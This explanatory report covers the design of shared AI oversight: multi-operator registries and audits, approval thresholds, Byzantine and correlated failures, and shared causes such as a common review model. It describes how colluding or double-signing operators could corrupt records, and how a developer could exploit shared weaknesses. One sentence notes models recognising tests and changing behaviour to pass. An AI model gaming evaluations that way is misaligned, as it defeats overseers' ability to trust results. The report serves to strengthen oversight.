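# How independent the operators of shared AI oversight must be

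## What shared AI oversight is and how its operators can fail

Shared AI oversight is the checking of AI systems by several organisations together, under a rule that none of them can settle a matter alone. The matter might be an evaluation (a set of tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves), an accident report, or a request to release a new model. An organisation that holds a copy of the official record, signs entries in it or votes on an audit result is an *operator*. The rule usually sets an *approval threshold*, the number of operators that must sign before an entry or result counts. For instance, five of seven bodies might have to sign before a test result enters the record, or two of three audit firms might have to approve before a company may go ahead.

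Oversight is shared because any one checker can fail without anybody noticing. It can make a mistake, lose its data, or come under pressure from the company it examines, on which it often depends for access and contracts. A second checker that works differently may catch the problem. In a small example from software review, *The Agent Record* (1F916 Protocol Project, 2026) reports that two outside parties audited the code behind a record-keeping system for AI agents within a single day. One read the code, the other ran it, and each found a security flaw in a different place. For similar reasons, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking AI companies to open their models to several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*).

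The gain depends on the second checker differing from the first in ways that matter. If both of those auditors had only read the code, with the same habits and tools, the second audit might well have found nothing new.

Shared oversight comes in two forms, which are easy to confuse because both rely on a vote. In a shared registry, several operators keep one record about AI systems on which regulators or the public rely. They must ensure that each entry comes from the body named on it, that nobody alters or deletes it later, and that everyone who consults the registry sees the same thing. In a shared audit, the operators judge whether a claim is true, such as whether a model is safe enough to release or whether a company follows its own safety rules. A registry can work perfectly and still be full of false reports. Audits also need a secure record, because a correct result can still do no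 good if someone can rewrite it afterwards. Some arrangements combine the two, so that an operator who signs vouches for both the record and the judgment in it.

### What exists in late 2026

California has gone furthest in law. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about who may audit AI systems. One of them, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), creates a class of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency designates as expert in assessing the risks of an AI system. In setting its criteria, the agency must consider whether an applicant depends in any way on the company it assesses for its operations or management. The company may pay the auditor at market rates, as long as the amount does not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, but a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence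 if someone later sues over harm.

The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law must register first (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or take on an audit where a financial, business or employment interest would be likely to impair their independence. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes the result as two tiers, with compulsory registration at the bottom and a voluntary state credential above it.

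Both bills are law, but most of the system they create is not yet in place. Nine days after signing them, Newsom brought the agency's deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The criteria for verification organisations are now due by 1 May 2027 and the auditor registry by 1 December 2027.

Neither law creates shared oversight in the sense used here. The registry is a list of auditors that one agency keeps, and one auditor is enough for an audit. The independence rules in SB 813 also don't address what verifiers have in common. Every criterion concerns the verifier itself or its tie to the company it assesses, so two designated organisations could share an owner, or run all their tests with the same AI model, and still meet every criterion. The agency could add criteria to close this gap, since the statute's list is a minimum.

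The same executive order asked for advice on going further. The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", came out on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The agency wrote it with the state's emergency services office and outside experts. They recommend binding safety standards for the large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). Licensed verification organisations would turn those standards into tests and pass unredacted findings to the state. The state could also revoke the licence of an auditor that loses its independence, and should consider assigning auditors to companies itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of this is law yet, that the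 legislature returns on 7 December, and that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. That shortage could make it hard to fill five or seven seats with organisations that do not draw on the same few people.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. Each company promises to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an "independent external auditor", and have a board committee read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord has no legal weight (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). It also contains no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards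 they will use (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026). Each company could comply by having one auditor of its own.

Registries that several operators sign jointly are mostly still designs. Two designs close to this idea circulated in 2026 as Internet-Drafts, working papers that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Individuals submitted both, and neither is a standard.

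The more ambitious proposal, *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), would give each AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, a permanent identity. Drake divides the work among a governance authority that makes policy, many competing registrars that enrol agents, and one registry operator that keeps the authoritative database. At the higher levels of assurance, each identity rests on a physical security device, and one device may back only one identity. Drake chose a single operator because the owner of one device could otherwise collect an identity from each of two rival registries. As a safeguard, a copy of the data is held in escrow so that a successor could take over.

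The 1F916 Protocol Project's design comes closer to joint signing. A registry keeps a log of events for each agent and signs a short cryptographic summary of it, every five minutes in the live version. Independent "witnesses" check that the new summary extends the last one they saw, countersign it, and publish the countersignature in a place the registry cannot write to. The method follows Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website security certificates. The design runs at one registry, which serves more than 600 AI agents. Nobody outside the project has yet rebuilt the checking software from the written specification.

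A witness in this system vouches only that the history is intact. When an agent commits a piece of its stored memory to the log, the entry proves that the content has not changed since, not that it was true. A registry can rewrite its past undetected only if every witness colludes, so the draft calls witness independence "the system's security parameter". But it defines a witness as independent of the registry and gives no test of whether two witnesses are independent of each other, the same omission as in the California statute.

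### False acceptance and stoppage

A shared arrangement can fail in two ways. In a *false acceptance*, it accepts a wrong or forged entry or audit result. Engineers call this a safety failure, using "safety" in a sense that predates AI safety. In a *stoppage*, it cannot accept a correct entry because too few operators can or will sign. Engineers call this a liveness failure.

False acceptance and stoppage do different damage. After a false acceptance, a regulator may allow the release of a dangerous model because a record looks sound, and may not find out for months. Stoppage is visible at once, but if an incident report waits three weeks for signatures, nobody gets the warning in that time, and officials who need an answer will start to work around a registry that keeps stalling. Raising the approval threshold makes false acceptance harder and stoppage more likely, so a designer cannot reduce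 both by adjusting the threshold alone.

### How a single operator fails

The simplest failure is an *outage*, in which an operator stops responding because its servers crash, it loses its signing key, or a court freezes its work. The operator signs nothing during an outage, so an outage by itself can contribute to stoppage but not to false acceptance.

An *honest error* is a wrong judgment by an operator that followed every rule. One common source is lack of time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) recounts that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release. It received four and cut the scope of its assessment to fit. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Another source is the model itself, since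 evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass. An honest error can lead an operator to sign a wrong entry or refuse a correct one. Cryptography does not help, because the signature on a mistaken judgment is genuine.

In a *Byzantine fault*, the worst case, an operator may behave in any way, including lying and conspiring with others. The name comes from a thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. An operator might show one version of the registry to a regulator and another to the public, or a thief who has stolen its key might sign in its name. The category covers both malice and malfunction because other operators often cannot tell them apart, and a design that tolerates any behaviour works in either case.

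*Collusion* is deliberate joint action by operators against the purpose of the arrangement. Every colluding operator also counts as Byzantine, but the separate term is useful because collusion is a relation between operators, and inspecting only one of them may not reveal it. For example, several operators might agree to approve a flattering evaluation for a developer whose fees they all want to keep. Their signatures would be valid and their copies of the record would match, so the registry would appear to be working properly.

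### Two pairs of coins

Operators can fail together by colluding, but they can also do so without any contact, as an example with two pairs of coins illustrates.

We toss the coins of the first pair separately. We glue the coins of the second pair side by side, both heads up, and toss them as one piece. If tails is a failure, each coin fails half of the time, so studying the coins one at a time would show no difference between the pairs. But both coins fail in a quarter of tosses when they are separate (½ × ½) and in half when they are glued.

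Two failures are *independent* when learning of one leaves the chance of the other unchanged, as with the separate coins. They are *correlated* when learning of one raises the chance of the other. For two operators that each fail with probability *p*, a single number ρ, the correlation coefficient, measures how strongly they are glued:

P(both fail) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

At ρ = 0 this gives *p*², the result for separate coins, and at ρ = 1 it gives *p*, the result for glued ones. Suppose each operator wrongly approves one bad entry in every hundred. If their errors are independent, both approve the same bad entry once in 10,000 cases. If their errors are perfectly correlated, it happens once in 100, and the second operator catches nothing the first misses. A correlation of only 0.1 gives about 11 cases in 10,000.

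The failures of real operators are linked by a *shared cause*, which is anything whose failure can affect several of them at once, such as an owner, a cloud provider, an AI model or a data source. The 1F916 Protocol Project found one in its own published code. Because of an arithmetic error, the checking routine would accept forged proofs about any log with more than about four billion entries. Any number of honest checkers running that code would have approved the same forgery.

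### A registry with seven operators

This report's running example is an invented arrangement in which seven operators hold a shared registry of frontier-model evaluations. Each entry records one model's test results and counts only after five of the seven operators have signed it.

| No. | Operator | Country | Cloud provider | AI model used in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State institute | X | P | M |
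| 2 | State institute | Y | Q | M |
| 3 | Nonprofit, money from foundation F | X | P | M |
| 4 | Nonprofit, money from foundation F | X | P | N |
| 5 | University | Z | Own servers | M |
| 6 | Firm, fees from AI developers | X | Q | N |
| 7 | Firm, fees from AI developers | Y | P | M |

The registry combines the two forms of shared oversight. An operator signs an entry to state that it is authentic and that the operator's own review found the evaluation sound. The operators use models M and N for that review, and these are not the models under evaluation. The cloud provider hosts the operator's copy of the registry and the software that signs entries.

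## Setting the number of operators and the approval threshold

The seven-operator registry accepts an entry once five operators have signed it. Seven is the smallest number of operators that can keep a single, working record even if any two of them behave arbitrarily, and with seven operators, five is the only threshold that works. Both numbers come from a 1980 computer science result, which is easiest to understand by starting with the milder case in which operators can go silent but never lie.

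### Surviving outages

Let n be the number of operators, q the approval threshold, and f the number of failed operators that the arrangement has to survive. If f operators are silent, the other n − f must be able to approve an entry without them. So the threshold cannot be higher than that:

q ≤ n − f

A low threshold causes a different problem. Suppose a network fault splits the operators into two groups that cannot reach each other, and during the fault a developer submits a corrected version of an evaluation. One group signs the original and the other signs the correction. If both groups are large enough to meet the threshold, the registry will have two contradictory entries for the same evaluation.

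Two versions of an entry cannot both be approved if any two groups large enough to approve an entry share a member, because an operator that follows the rules signs only one version. Two groups of q operators, drawn from n, share at least 2q − n members. 2q − n must therefore be at least 1, so q must be more than half of n. Since q is also at most n − f, n − f must be more than half of n, which means n must be more than 2f.

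The smallest arrangement that survives f outages therefore has 2f + 1 operators and a threshold of f + 1, a simple majority. Three operators survive one outage, five survive two, and seven survive three with a threshold of four.

### Surviving operators that lie

Majority rule can fail if even one operator is Byzantine. Suppose our registry of seven operators had a threshold of four, and operator 7 conspired with a developer that had run the same safety test twice, with a bad result the first time and a good one the second. Operator 7 sends the first report to operators 1, 2 and 3 and the second to operators 4, 5 and 6, then signs both. Each version now has four valid signatures, so the developer can show a regulator whichever entry it prefers, even though the other six operators followed every rule.

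The two approving groups did overlap, but only in operator 7. To prevent the fraud, the overlap has to be so large that it would contain an honest operator even if every Byzantine operator were in it. (An operator counts as honest here if it follows the rules, even when its judgment is wrong.) That gives a stricter condition:

2q − n > f

The other operators must also be able to reach the threshold if the Byzantine operators refuse to sign, so q ≤ n − f still applies. Substituting q = n − f into the stricter condition gives n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. The smallest group that tolerates f Byzantine operators therefore has 3f + 1 members and a threshold of 2f + 1.

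Tolerating two Byzantine operators (f = 2) requires seven operators and a threshold of five. Any two groups of five share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 operators. At most two of those three are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. An honest operator signs only one version, so two conflicting versions cannot both reach five signatures. If the two Byzantine operators withhold their signatures, the five honest ones can still meet the threshold. A threshold of six would let two operators stop the registry by refusing to sign.

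Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that 3f + 1 computer processors are both sufficient and necessary to tolerate f faulty ones when they have to agree on a value such as a clock time or a sensor reading. According to a later note on the paper, engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

To see why three processors are too few, call them A, B and C, and suppose C is faulty. C tells A that its value is 1 and tells B that its value is 2. When A and B compare what they heard, their reports conflict. A cannot tell whether C is lying or C is honest and B is misreporting what C said. If C is honest, A has to record 1, and since A cannot tell the two cases apart, it must record 1 in both. By the same reasoning B must record 2, so two honest processors end up with different records.

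*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) extends the proof to larger groups by reducing them to the three-general case. If a method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the part of f generals. One traitor among the three would control at most f of the imaginary generals, so the method would solve the three-general problem, which has no solution. The paper also shows that requiring only approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, does not lower the number of generals needed.

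### What signatures change

Both proofs depend on a liar being able to misreport what someone else said, which digital signatures prevent. If operators 1 and 4 in the example above compare their entries, they will find operator 7's signature on both versions, and only operator 7 could have signed them.

Lamport and colleagues prove that unforgeable signatures make the problem solvable for any number of traitors. In their example with three generals, a treacherous commander signs an order to attack for one lieutenant and an order to retreat for the other. The lieutenants forward the orders to each other, see his signature on both, and apply the same fixed rule for choosing between them. According to the later note on the 1980 paper, 2f + 1 processors are enough to tolerate f Byzantine ones when they use signatures. On that basis, seven operators could tolerate three Byzantine ones instead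 of two.

But the method works only if a general can tell a missing message from a late one. A registry would therefore need a deadline by which every operator has received and forwarded every version, after which the others treat silence as a fault. If a power failure or a court order keeps an honest operator from forwarding a conflicting version in time, the rest may accept an entry without learning of the conflict.

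With 3f + 1 operators and a threshold of 2f + 1, the record stays consistent without a deadline, because any two approving groups overlap however late messages arrive. Delays can only stop the registry. This seems the safer basis for a registry run by state institutes, charities, firms and a university in three countries. A transparency log is another option. It lets outsiders detect two versions of the record after the fact, but it does not stop the registry from accepting them.

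### Forgers and blockers

Engineers call a rule such as "five of seven" a k-of-n rule, where k is the threshold q. Under any such rule, q colluding operators can put whatever they like into the record, and if n − q + 1 operators are absent, nothing can be added to it. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, which is eight for seven operators. Each extra signature required therefore means that it takes one more colluder to control the record and one fewer absentee to halt it.

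| Threshold (of 7) | Colluders who can forge an entry | Double signers who can get two versions accepted | Absentees who can block every entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Under a five-of-seven rule, five operators would have to collude to get an entry accepted that no honest operator would sign. People often give five as the number needed for any corruption, but three operators can get two versions of an entry accepted, by the method that operator 7 used above, or stop the registry altogether.

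Adding operators can weaken the registry. If an eighth joins and the threshold stays at five, two approving groups may share only two members, and two Byzantine operators could then get conflicting entries accepted. Raising the threshold to six restores the old protection. With nine operators and a threshold of six, the registry still tolerates only two Byzantine operators, but one honest operator can be offline at the same time. Tolerating three Byzantine operators takes ten operators and a threshold of seven.

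### The cryptologists' lost key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of experts in this kind of mathematics, set the threshold too high in an online election. The association, which runs the Crypto and Eurocrypt conferences, was electing three directors and four officers, and voting was due to run from 13 October to 14 November (IACR 2025). It used Helios, a system that protects ballots with encryption.

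The three members of the election committee acted as trustees. Each held one part of the key, and Helios needed all three parts to decrypt the result. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) recounts that one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, and the association had to annul the election. The announcement, forwarded in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), describes the loss as "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". According to the announcement, the system was designed so that no two trustees could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes.

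This was a three-of-three rule, a smaller version of the one in the last row of the table. Three people would have had to collude to break the secrecy of the ballot, but the absence of any one of them was enough to destroy the election. According to heise online's *WTF*, the association seems to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out.

The association began a new election on 21 November, with the same voters and candidates. It also adopted a two-of-three threshold and promised clearer written procedures, according to the news site DIGIT. Under the new rule, any one trustee can lose a key without harm, but any two can now collude, which the original design was meant to prevent. Readers of Schneier's post noticed this at once. One of them, Clive Robinson, worked out that five trustees with a threshold of three would have provided both protections, since two trustees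 could not collude and two could lose their keys. This is the 2f + 1 rule with f = 2, and it requires two more trustees.

The case applies to an oversight registry with one difference. No replacement for Yung could have opened the ballots, because they were already locked under the old key. In a registry, an operator that loses its signing key can no longer sign new entries, but the old ones stay readable and the operator can get a new key. If a single administrator can approve new keys, that administrator can issue keys in the names of five operators and forge any entry. Replacing a key therefore needs at least as many approvals as accepting an entry.

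A registry can also use different thresholds for different kinds of statement. For a statement that a model is safe to release, wrongly accepting it is the greater danger, so a high threshold makes sense. For a warning about an accident, delay may do more harm than error. If three of seven signatures were enough to publish a warning, five operators would have to fail to sign to suppress it. Two contradictory warnings could then appear at the same time, but a regulator who saw both would at least know that something needed checking.

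### Adding honest error

The analysis so far assumes that every operator is either Byzantine or honest, and that honest operators always recognise a correct entry. Lamport and colleagues aim to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but say they do not attempt to define a bad plan. They also note that majority voting relies on all working processors producing the same output. This is a reasonable assumption for processors running the same calculation on the same input, but not for seven organisations judging whether an evaluation of an AI model was sound.

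*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) extends the arithmetic to cover wrong judgments. In the paper, a group of AI agents votes on changes to a computer system, such as whether to let a program that can only read live data also alter it. Every agent can prove its identity, examine the same request, sign once and answer on time, and the group can still approve a change that breaks a security boundary. He and Yu call such mistakes "epistemic faults", which correspond to honest error in this report. Their threshold proofs only count signatures, so they also apply when the voters are organisations.

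They add two quantities to f. The first, e, is the largest number of honest operators that will endorse the same wrong entry. The second, u, is the largest number of honest operators that will fail to endorse a correct one, because they wrongly reject it, abstain or answer too late. Each limit may be exceeded with a small probability that the designer picks, and e and u depend on that choice.

The threshold then has to meet three conditions.

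A wrong entry can collect signatures from all f Byzantine operators and from e honest operators who are mistaken, so the approval threshold q must be greater than f + e.

The approval threshold must satisfy q > (n + f)/2, which is the earlier overlap condition, 2q − n > f, rearranged. It has no term for honest error because a mistaken operator still signs only one version of an entry.

With n operators, the approval threshold q must be at most n − f − u, so that a correct entry can still pass when all f Byzantine operators withhold their signatures and u honest ones fail to sign.

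If e and u are both zero, the conditions reduce to n > 3f, the 1980 result. If e and f are both zero and u counts outages, they reduce to n > 2u, the rule for outages.

Take n = 7 and f = 1, and suppose that up to e = 3 honest operators may endorse the same wrong entry and up to u = 1 may fail to endorse a correct one. The threshold must be above 1 + 3 = 4, above (7 + 1)/2 = 4, and no higher than 7 − 1 − 1 = 5, so it must be five. If e rises to 4, the threshold must be six, which is possible only if u = 0. If e rises to 5, no threshold works, because it would have to be seven and the Byzantine operator can refuse to sign, leaving at most six signatures certain to be available.

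He and Yu use almost the same numbers to illustrate why variety matters. They compare seven copies of one AI model, with e = 5 and u = 2, to a mixed group of seven from three model families, with e = 2 and u = 1. The mixed group can operate safely at a threshold of five, but no threshold is safe for the copies. They made up these figures to show the calculation, so the example is not evidence that mixing models reduces e by that much, or at all.

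The same conditions show how much room for error the five-of-seven registry has.

| Byzantine operators (f) | Honest operators that may endorse the same wrong entry (e) | Honest operators that may fail to endorse a correct entry (u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 4 | up to 2 |
| 1 | up to 3 | up to 1 |
| 2 | up to 2 | 0 |

As the last row shows, the registry "survives two Byzantine operators" only if the other five are all available and all judge correctly whenever a sound entry comes in. If two operators refuse to sign and a third is closed for a holiday, the registry stops. A designer who expects ordinary absences should either plan for only one Byzantine operator or recruit more members. Tolerating two Byzantine operators and one absentee requires n > 3f + 2u = 8, so at least nine operators.

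Some designers may be unable to separate honest error from collusion. If four operators approve the same bad evaluation, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether they conspired. He and Yu offer a cautious shortcut that counts mistaken operators as Byzantine and requires n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1. With f = 1 and e = 3, this raises the number of operators from seven to 13. He and Yu call the shortcut deliberately pessimistic because it treats honest operators as if they might sign two versions of an entry, which they do not do. It also leaves out u.

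### Why agreement cannot establish that a judgment is right

He and Yu prove that no voting rule can do without e, even one that gives trusted operators more weight or adds another round of votes.

Even when no operator is Byzantine, five honest operators can mistakenly sign an entry for an unsound evaluation. The registry then meets every requirement of the 1980 theory of agreement, but the entry is still wrong, so agreement among operators does not imply that an entry is correct.

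The general proof covers any rule that decides only from who signed and what they declared. A rule must accept some pattern of signatures, or it would never accept an entry. That pattern can arise when the evaluation is sound, and also when it is unsound and the operators who signed are all mistaken in the same way. The rule has the same information in both cases, so it accepts the unsound evaluation too. Weights and further rounds do not help, because the rule still relies only on declarations from the same operators.

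Solving this problem requires something besides the votes. He and Yu list a mechanical test of correctness, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, and a justified limit on how many honest operators will make the same mistake. Which of these a registry can use depends on the entry. If an entry reports that a model answered 412 of 500 test questions correctly, an operator with access to the model can run the questions again. If the entry also states that this score makes the model safe to release, no such test exists for that claim, and the registry has to rely on a limit on shared mistakes. It therefore makes sense to record the measurement and the judgment separately, so that signatures on the measurement do not make the judgment look equally certain.

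### The floor that copies leave

He and Yu's other negative result concerns reviewers that are copies of the same AI model. Suppose a group of operators is large enough to meet the threshold on its own, and a hidden flaw would make all of them endorse the same wrong entry. The registry accepts that entry whenever the flaw takes effect, so the probability of a false acceptance is at least the probability that the flaw takes effect. He and Yu call this a floor because adding more copies does not lower it.

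The example registry has this problem. Operators 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 all use model M in their reviews, and five signatures are enough to accept an evaluation. Suppose that in one evaluation out of 200, model M overlooks a serious defect and the staff at all five operators trust its report. The registry then accepts at least one unsound evaluation in every 200, however careful operators 4 and 6 are, because it does not need their signatures. Adding ten more operators that use model M would not change that figure, as long as M's users could still meet the threshold on their own.

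Raising the threshold to six would require at least one signature from operator 4 or 6, which both use model N. That would remove the floor in the form that He and Yu prove, but two absentees could then stop the registry. And if either operator 4 or operator 6 were Byzantine, it could supply the sixth signature whenever model M failed. No threshold works in this case, where f = 1 and e = 5, so the remedy has to be a change in what the operators use.

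The floor depends on how much each operator relies on the model. If staff at one of the five operators check the model's findings properly, they will sometimes refuse to sign, leaving M's users one signature short. The relevant probability is therefore that the model fails and all five operators miss the failure, which may be much lower than the model's own error rate.

### Where f, e and u come from

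All of these results are conditional. A threshold that meets the three conditions will work if at most f operators are Byzantine, at most e honest ones make the same mistake and at most u fail to sign, but the arithmetic doesn't establish that these limits hold. For example, a seven-member registry tolerates two Byzantine operators under the formula n = 3f + 1, but the formula can't predict how many there will be.

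The limits e and u also hold only with some probability. In He and Yu's illustration, each may be exceeded 5% of the time, so the combined guarantee can fail up to 10% of the time. That would be a poor standard for approving the release of a dangerous model. Stricter limits require more evidence, and He and Yu warn that a few hundred test cases cannot support a claim that something will happen only once in a million. The estimates also go out of date when an operator changes the model it uses.

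An estimate of e can also fail when somebody can choose what the operators see. Suppose the designer samples ordinary evaluations and finds that no more than two operators ever make the same mistake. A developer who has learned which weaknesses the operators share could submit an evaluation that exploits them, and five operators might then be wrong together. The estimate, though accurate for ordinary evaluations, does not apply to this one. He and Yu respond that the designer must set e for the worst case an adversary could choose, or count the operators the adversary can influence as Byzantine. Either change uses up the margin quickly. In the five-of-seven registry, the overlap fails if f exceeds 2, and when f is 2, e can be at most 2.

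The value of f is at least as uncertain, because it depends on whether operators fail separately. Suppose each of the seven has a 5% chance of being corrupt in a given year. If these chances are independent, three or more will be corrupt in the same year about once in 270 years, and a designer might reasonably accept f = 2. Now suppose one owner secretly controls three of the operators and has the same 5% chance of being corrupt. More than two operators will then be corrupt at least once in 20 years on average. The registry lists the same seven names and the same threshold either way, and nobody could tell the two cases apart from the signatures.

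## Counting shared causes instead of operators

The threshold arithmetic treats every group of f operators alike, which is a mistake if three operators secretly share an owner. A better way is to list the sets of operators that can fail together instead of using a single number. Raising f to three would also cover the shared owner, but it would take ten operators, and most of the added protection would be against groups of three with nothing in common.

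### Sets that fail together

Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, worked out how to account for shared causes of failure in databases that keep copies on many servers. Their "fail-prone system" is a list of sets of servers, chosen so that at any time one of the sets contains all the faulty servers. The assumption that any two of seven servers may fail becomes a list of all 21 pairs. A designer who knows that certain servers are close together, have the same administrator or run the same software can list them as one set.

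The approval rule then has to meet two requirements. Here an approving group is any group of operators whose signatures are enough to accept an entry.

- **Availability:** for every listed set, some approving group has no members in it, so entries can still pass when the whole set fails.
- **Consistency:** the members that two approving groups share never all belong to one listed set, because they could then sign two versions of an entry.

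Consistency and availability together require that no three listed sets cover every operator. Suppose three listed sets, A, B and C, did. Availability guarantees an approving group entirely outside A and another entirely outside B. Any members these groups share lie outside both A and B, so they would all lie in C, which would violate consistency. The condition is also sufficient. Whenever it holds, a registry can accept an entry once everybody outside some listed set has signed it.

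If the list contains every set of f operators, three of these sets can cover everyone exactly when n is 3f or less, so the condition becomes n > 3f. For outages, any shared member is enough, and the two approving groups share no one only if A and B together cover everyone. The condition is then that no two listed sets cover everyone, which gives n > 2f for sets of f operators.

Hirt and Maurer studied a similar problem in cryptography in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (2000). They examined how people who distrust one another can compute a result together when an adversary may corrupt any one set of participants on a list, called an adversary structure. Earlier results held only if fewer than a third of the participants cheated, or fewer than half in some settings. Smith and Stiglic, in *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against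 Q^2 adversary structures*, credit Hirt and Maurer with extending these results to lists in which no three sets, or no two in those settings, together include every participant.

Junqueira and Marzullo (2003), in *On the Generalization of n > k *, t*, generalized the pattern. If a problem requires n > kf when any f of the n members may fail, then with a list of the sets that may fail together, it requires that no k listed sets include every member between them. They conjectured, but did not prove, that existing methods for solving such problems carry over automatically.

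If a registry stores data without signatures, a reader cannot tell a true copy from an altered one. Malkhi and Reiter show that no four of the listed sets may then include every operator between them. For sets of f operators, this means the number of operators n must exceed 4f, so seven operators could tolerate only one Byzantine operator, instead of the two they could tolerate with signatures. A registry should therefore give a regulator the signatures along with the entry, not only a web page that reports the entry as approved.

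A list can also show that a smaller group is enough. In *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures*, Junqueira and Marzullo describe the same information in terms of the operators that keep working. A *core* is a smallest possible set whose members will, for practical purposes, never all fail together. A *survivor set* is a smallest possible set that includes a member of every core, and at any time all the members of at least one survivor set are working. The two descriptions are equivalent because the operators outside a survivor set form one of Malkhi and Reiter's listed sets.

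One of Junqueira and Marzullo's examples has five computers, a to e. Any two of a, b and c may fail together, while d and e each fail only alone. Two computers can fail at once, so the rule n > 3f requires seven. Yet no three of the listed sets cover all five computers, because d and e take up two sets and no single set contains a, b and c. Junqueira and Marzullo's method lets these five computers reach agreement even if the faulty ones lie, provided messages arrive within a known time.

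The example registry fares worse because its seven operators depend on only three hosts. Cloud provider P hosts operators 1, 3, 4 and 7, provider Q hosts 2 and 6, and operator 5 runs its own servers. If an intruder could take over any one of the three hosts, no approval rule, including five of seven, could keep the record both consistent and running unless it relied on deadlines for messages.

If the hosts only suffer outages, a working rule exists, because no two of the sets include every operator between them. But the rule would have to let operators 2, 5 and 6 together approve entries without anyone else whenever P was down, so three mistaken operators could put a false evaluation into the registry. If operators cannot review without their AI model, no rule can handle the withdrawal of either M or N, because every operator uses one of the two.

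The theory also assumes that all operators that fail at the same time belong to one listed set. A designer who wants the system to survive an outage at P during a legal dispute in country X has to list all the operators affected by either event as one set, which here contains five of the seven.

### Finding the fewest causes

The covering conditions protect the record, whether or not its entries are true. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) applies a similar idea to wrong judgments. It is a companion to their paper on honest error and also deals with AI agents that vote on changes to computer systems, but its method needs only a list of voters and what each depends on.

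The designer first lists the causes that could lead a voter to a wrong judgment, such as a data source, a software tool or an AI model, and marks every voter each cause can reach. Each voter also gets one separate cause for its own mistakes, which reaches no other voter. The designer then looks for the smallest number of causes that together reach enough voters to approve something. This number, which He and Yu call the "Structural Epistemic Cut", can more plainly be called the *cause count*.

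In one example, five reviewers vote and three approvals are enough. Three of the reviewers read the same stale data source, so the cause count is one. If the stale source reached only two reviewers, the count would be two, because a third reviewer would have to go wrong for some other reason. If the reviewers shared no sources, the count would be three.

For a rule that requires q signatures, let h(s) be the largest number of operators that any s causes can reach together. The cause count is the smallest s for which h(s) ≥ q. To make sure that at least three causes must fail, a designer checks that no two causes together reach q operators. A quicker estimate uses only the cause that reaches the most operators. If that cause reaches r operators, the cause count is at least q/r, rounded up, and at most q, because q private causes always suffice.

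He and Yu prove that the cause count is a lower limit on how many things must go wrong before the group approves something unsafe. The proof assumes that approving an unsafe proposal counts as an error, that every such error traces back to at least one listed cause, and that the designer has not missed any operator that a cause reaches. Under these assumptions, if the count is three, one or two failures on the list are not enough to make the group approve an unsafe proposal.

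### Why adding operators does not help

A group of any size can have a cause count of one, because a single cause may affect every member.

Discovering another shared cause can lower the count or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, because any combination of causes that was enough to reach an approving group is still enough after the list grows. He and Yu give the example of two reviewers who must both approve. Each gets its data from a separate service, so the count appears to be two. If both services turn out to query the same database, the count falls to one, although only the designer's knowledge of the system has changed. An incomplete investigation therefore tends to overestimate the count.

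If the threshold stays the same and the existing operators keep their dependencies, adding operators never raises the cause count. In the vote with the stale data source, suppose ten more reviewers join, each with its own source. The three original reviewers can still approve a proposal without any of the newcomers' signatures, so the stale source is still enough to get a proposal approved.

Raising the threshold can help, but it also increases the risk of stoppage. If the original vote needed four approvals out of five, the stale source would reach only three reviewers, one too few, and the count would rise to two. The alternative is to replace some of the reviewers who share the source or give them a different one.

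### The seven-operator registry

The table below applies the method to the example registry. A cause that affects five operators can produce a false acceptance by itself. He and Yu count only approvals, because a refusal is the safe outcome in their system. In an oversight registry, stoppage is also a risk, and the same method can also be used to count the causes that could make three operators absent, which is enough to block every entry.

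| Shared cause | Operators it reaches | Enough for a false acceptance (five)? | Enough for a stoppage (three)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud provider P | 1, 3, 4, 7 | No, one short | Yes |
| Country X | 1, 3, 4, 6 | No, one short | Yes |
| Model N | 4, 6 | No | No |
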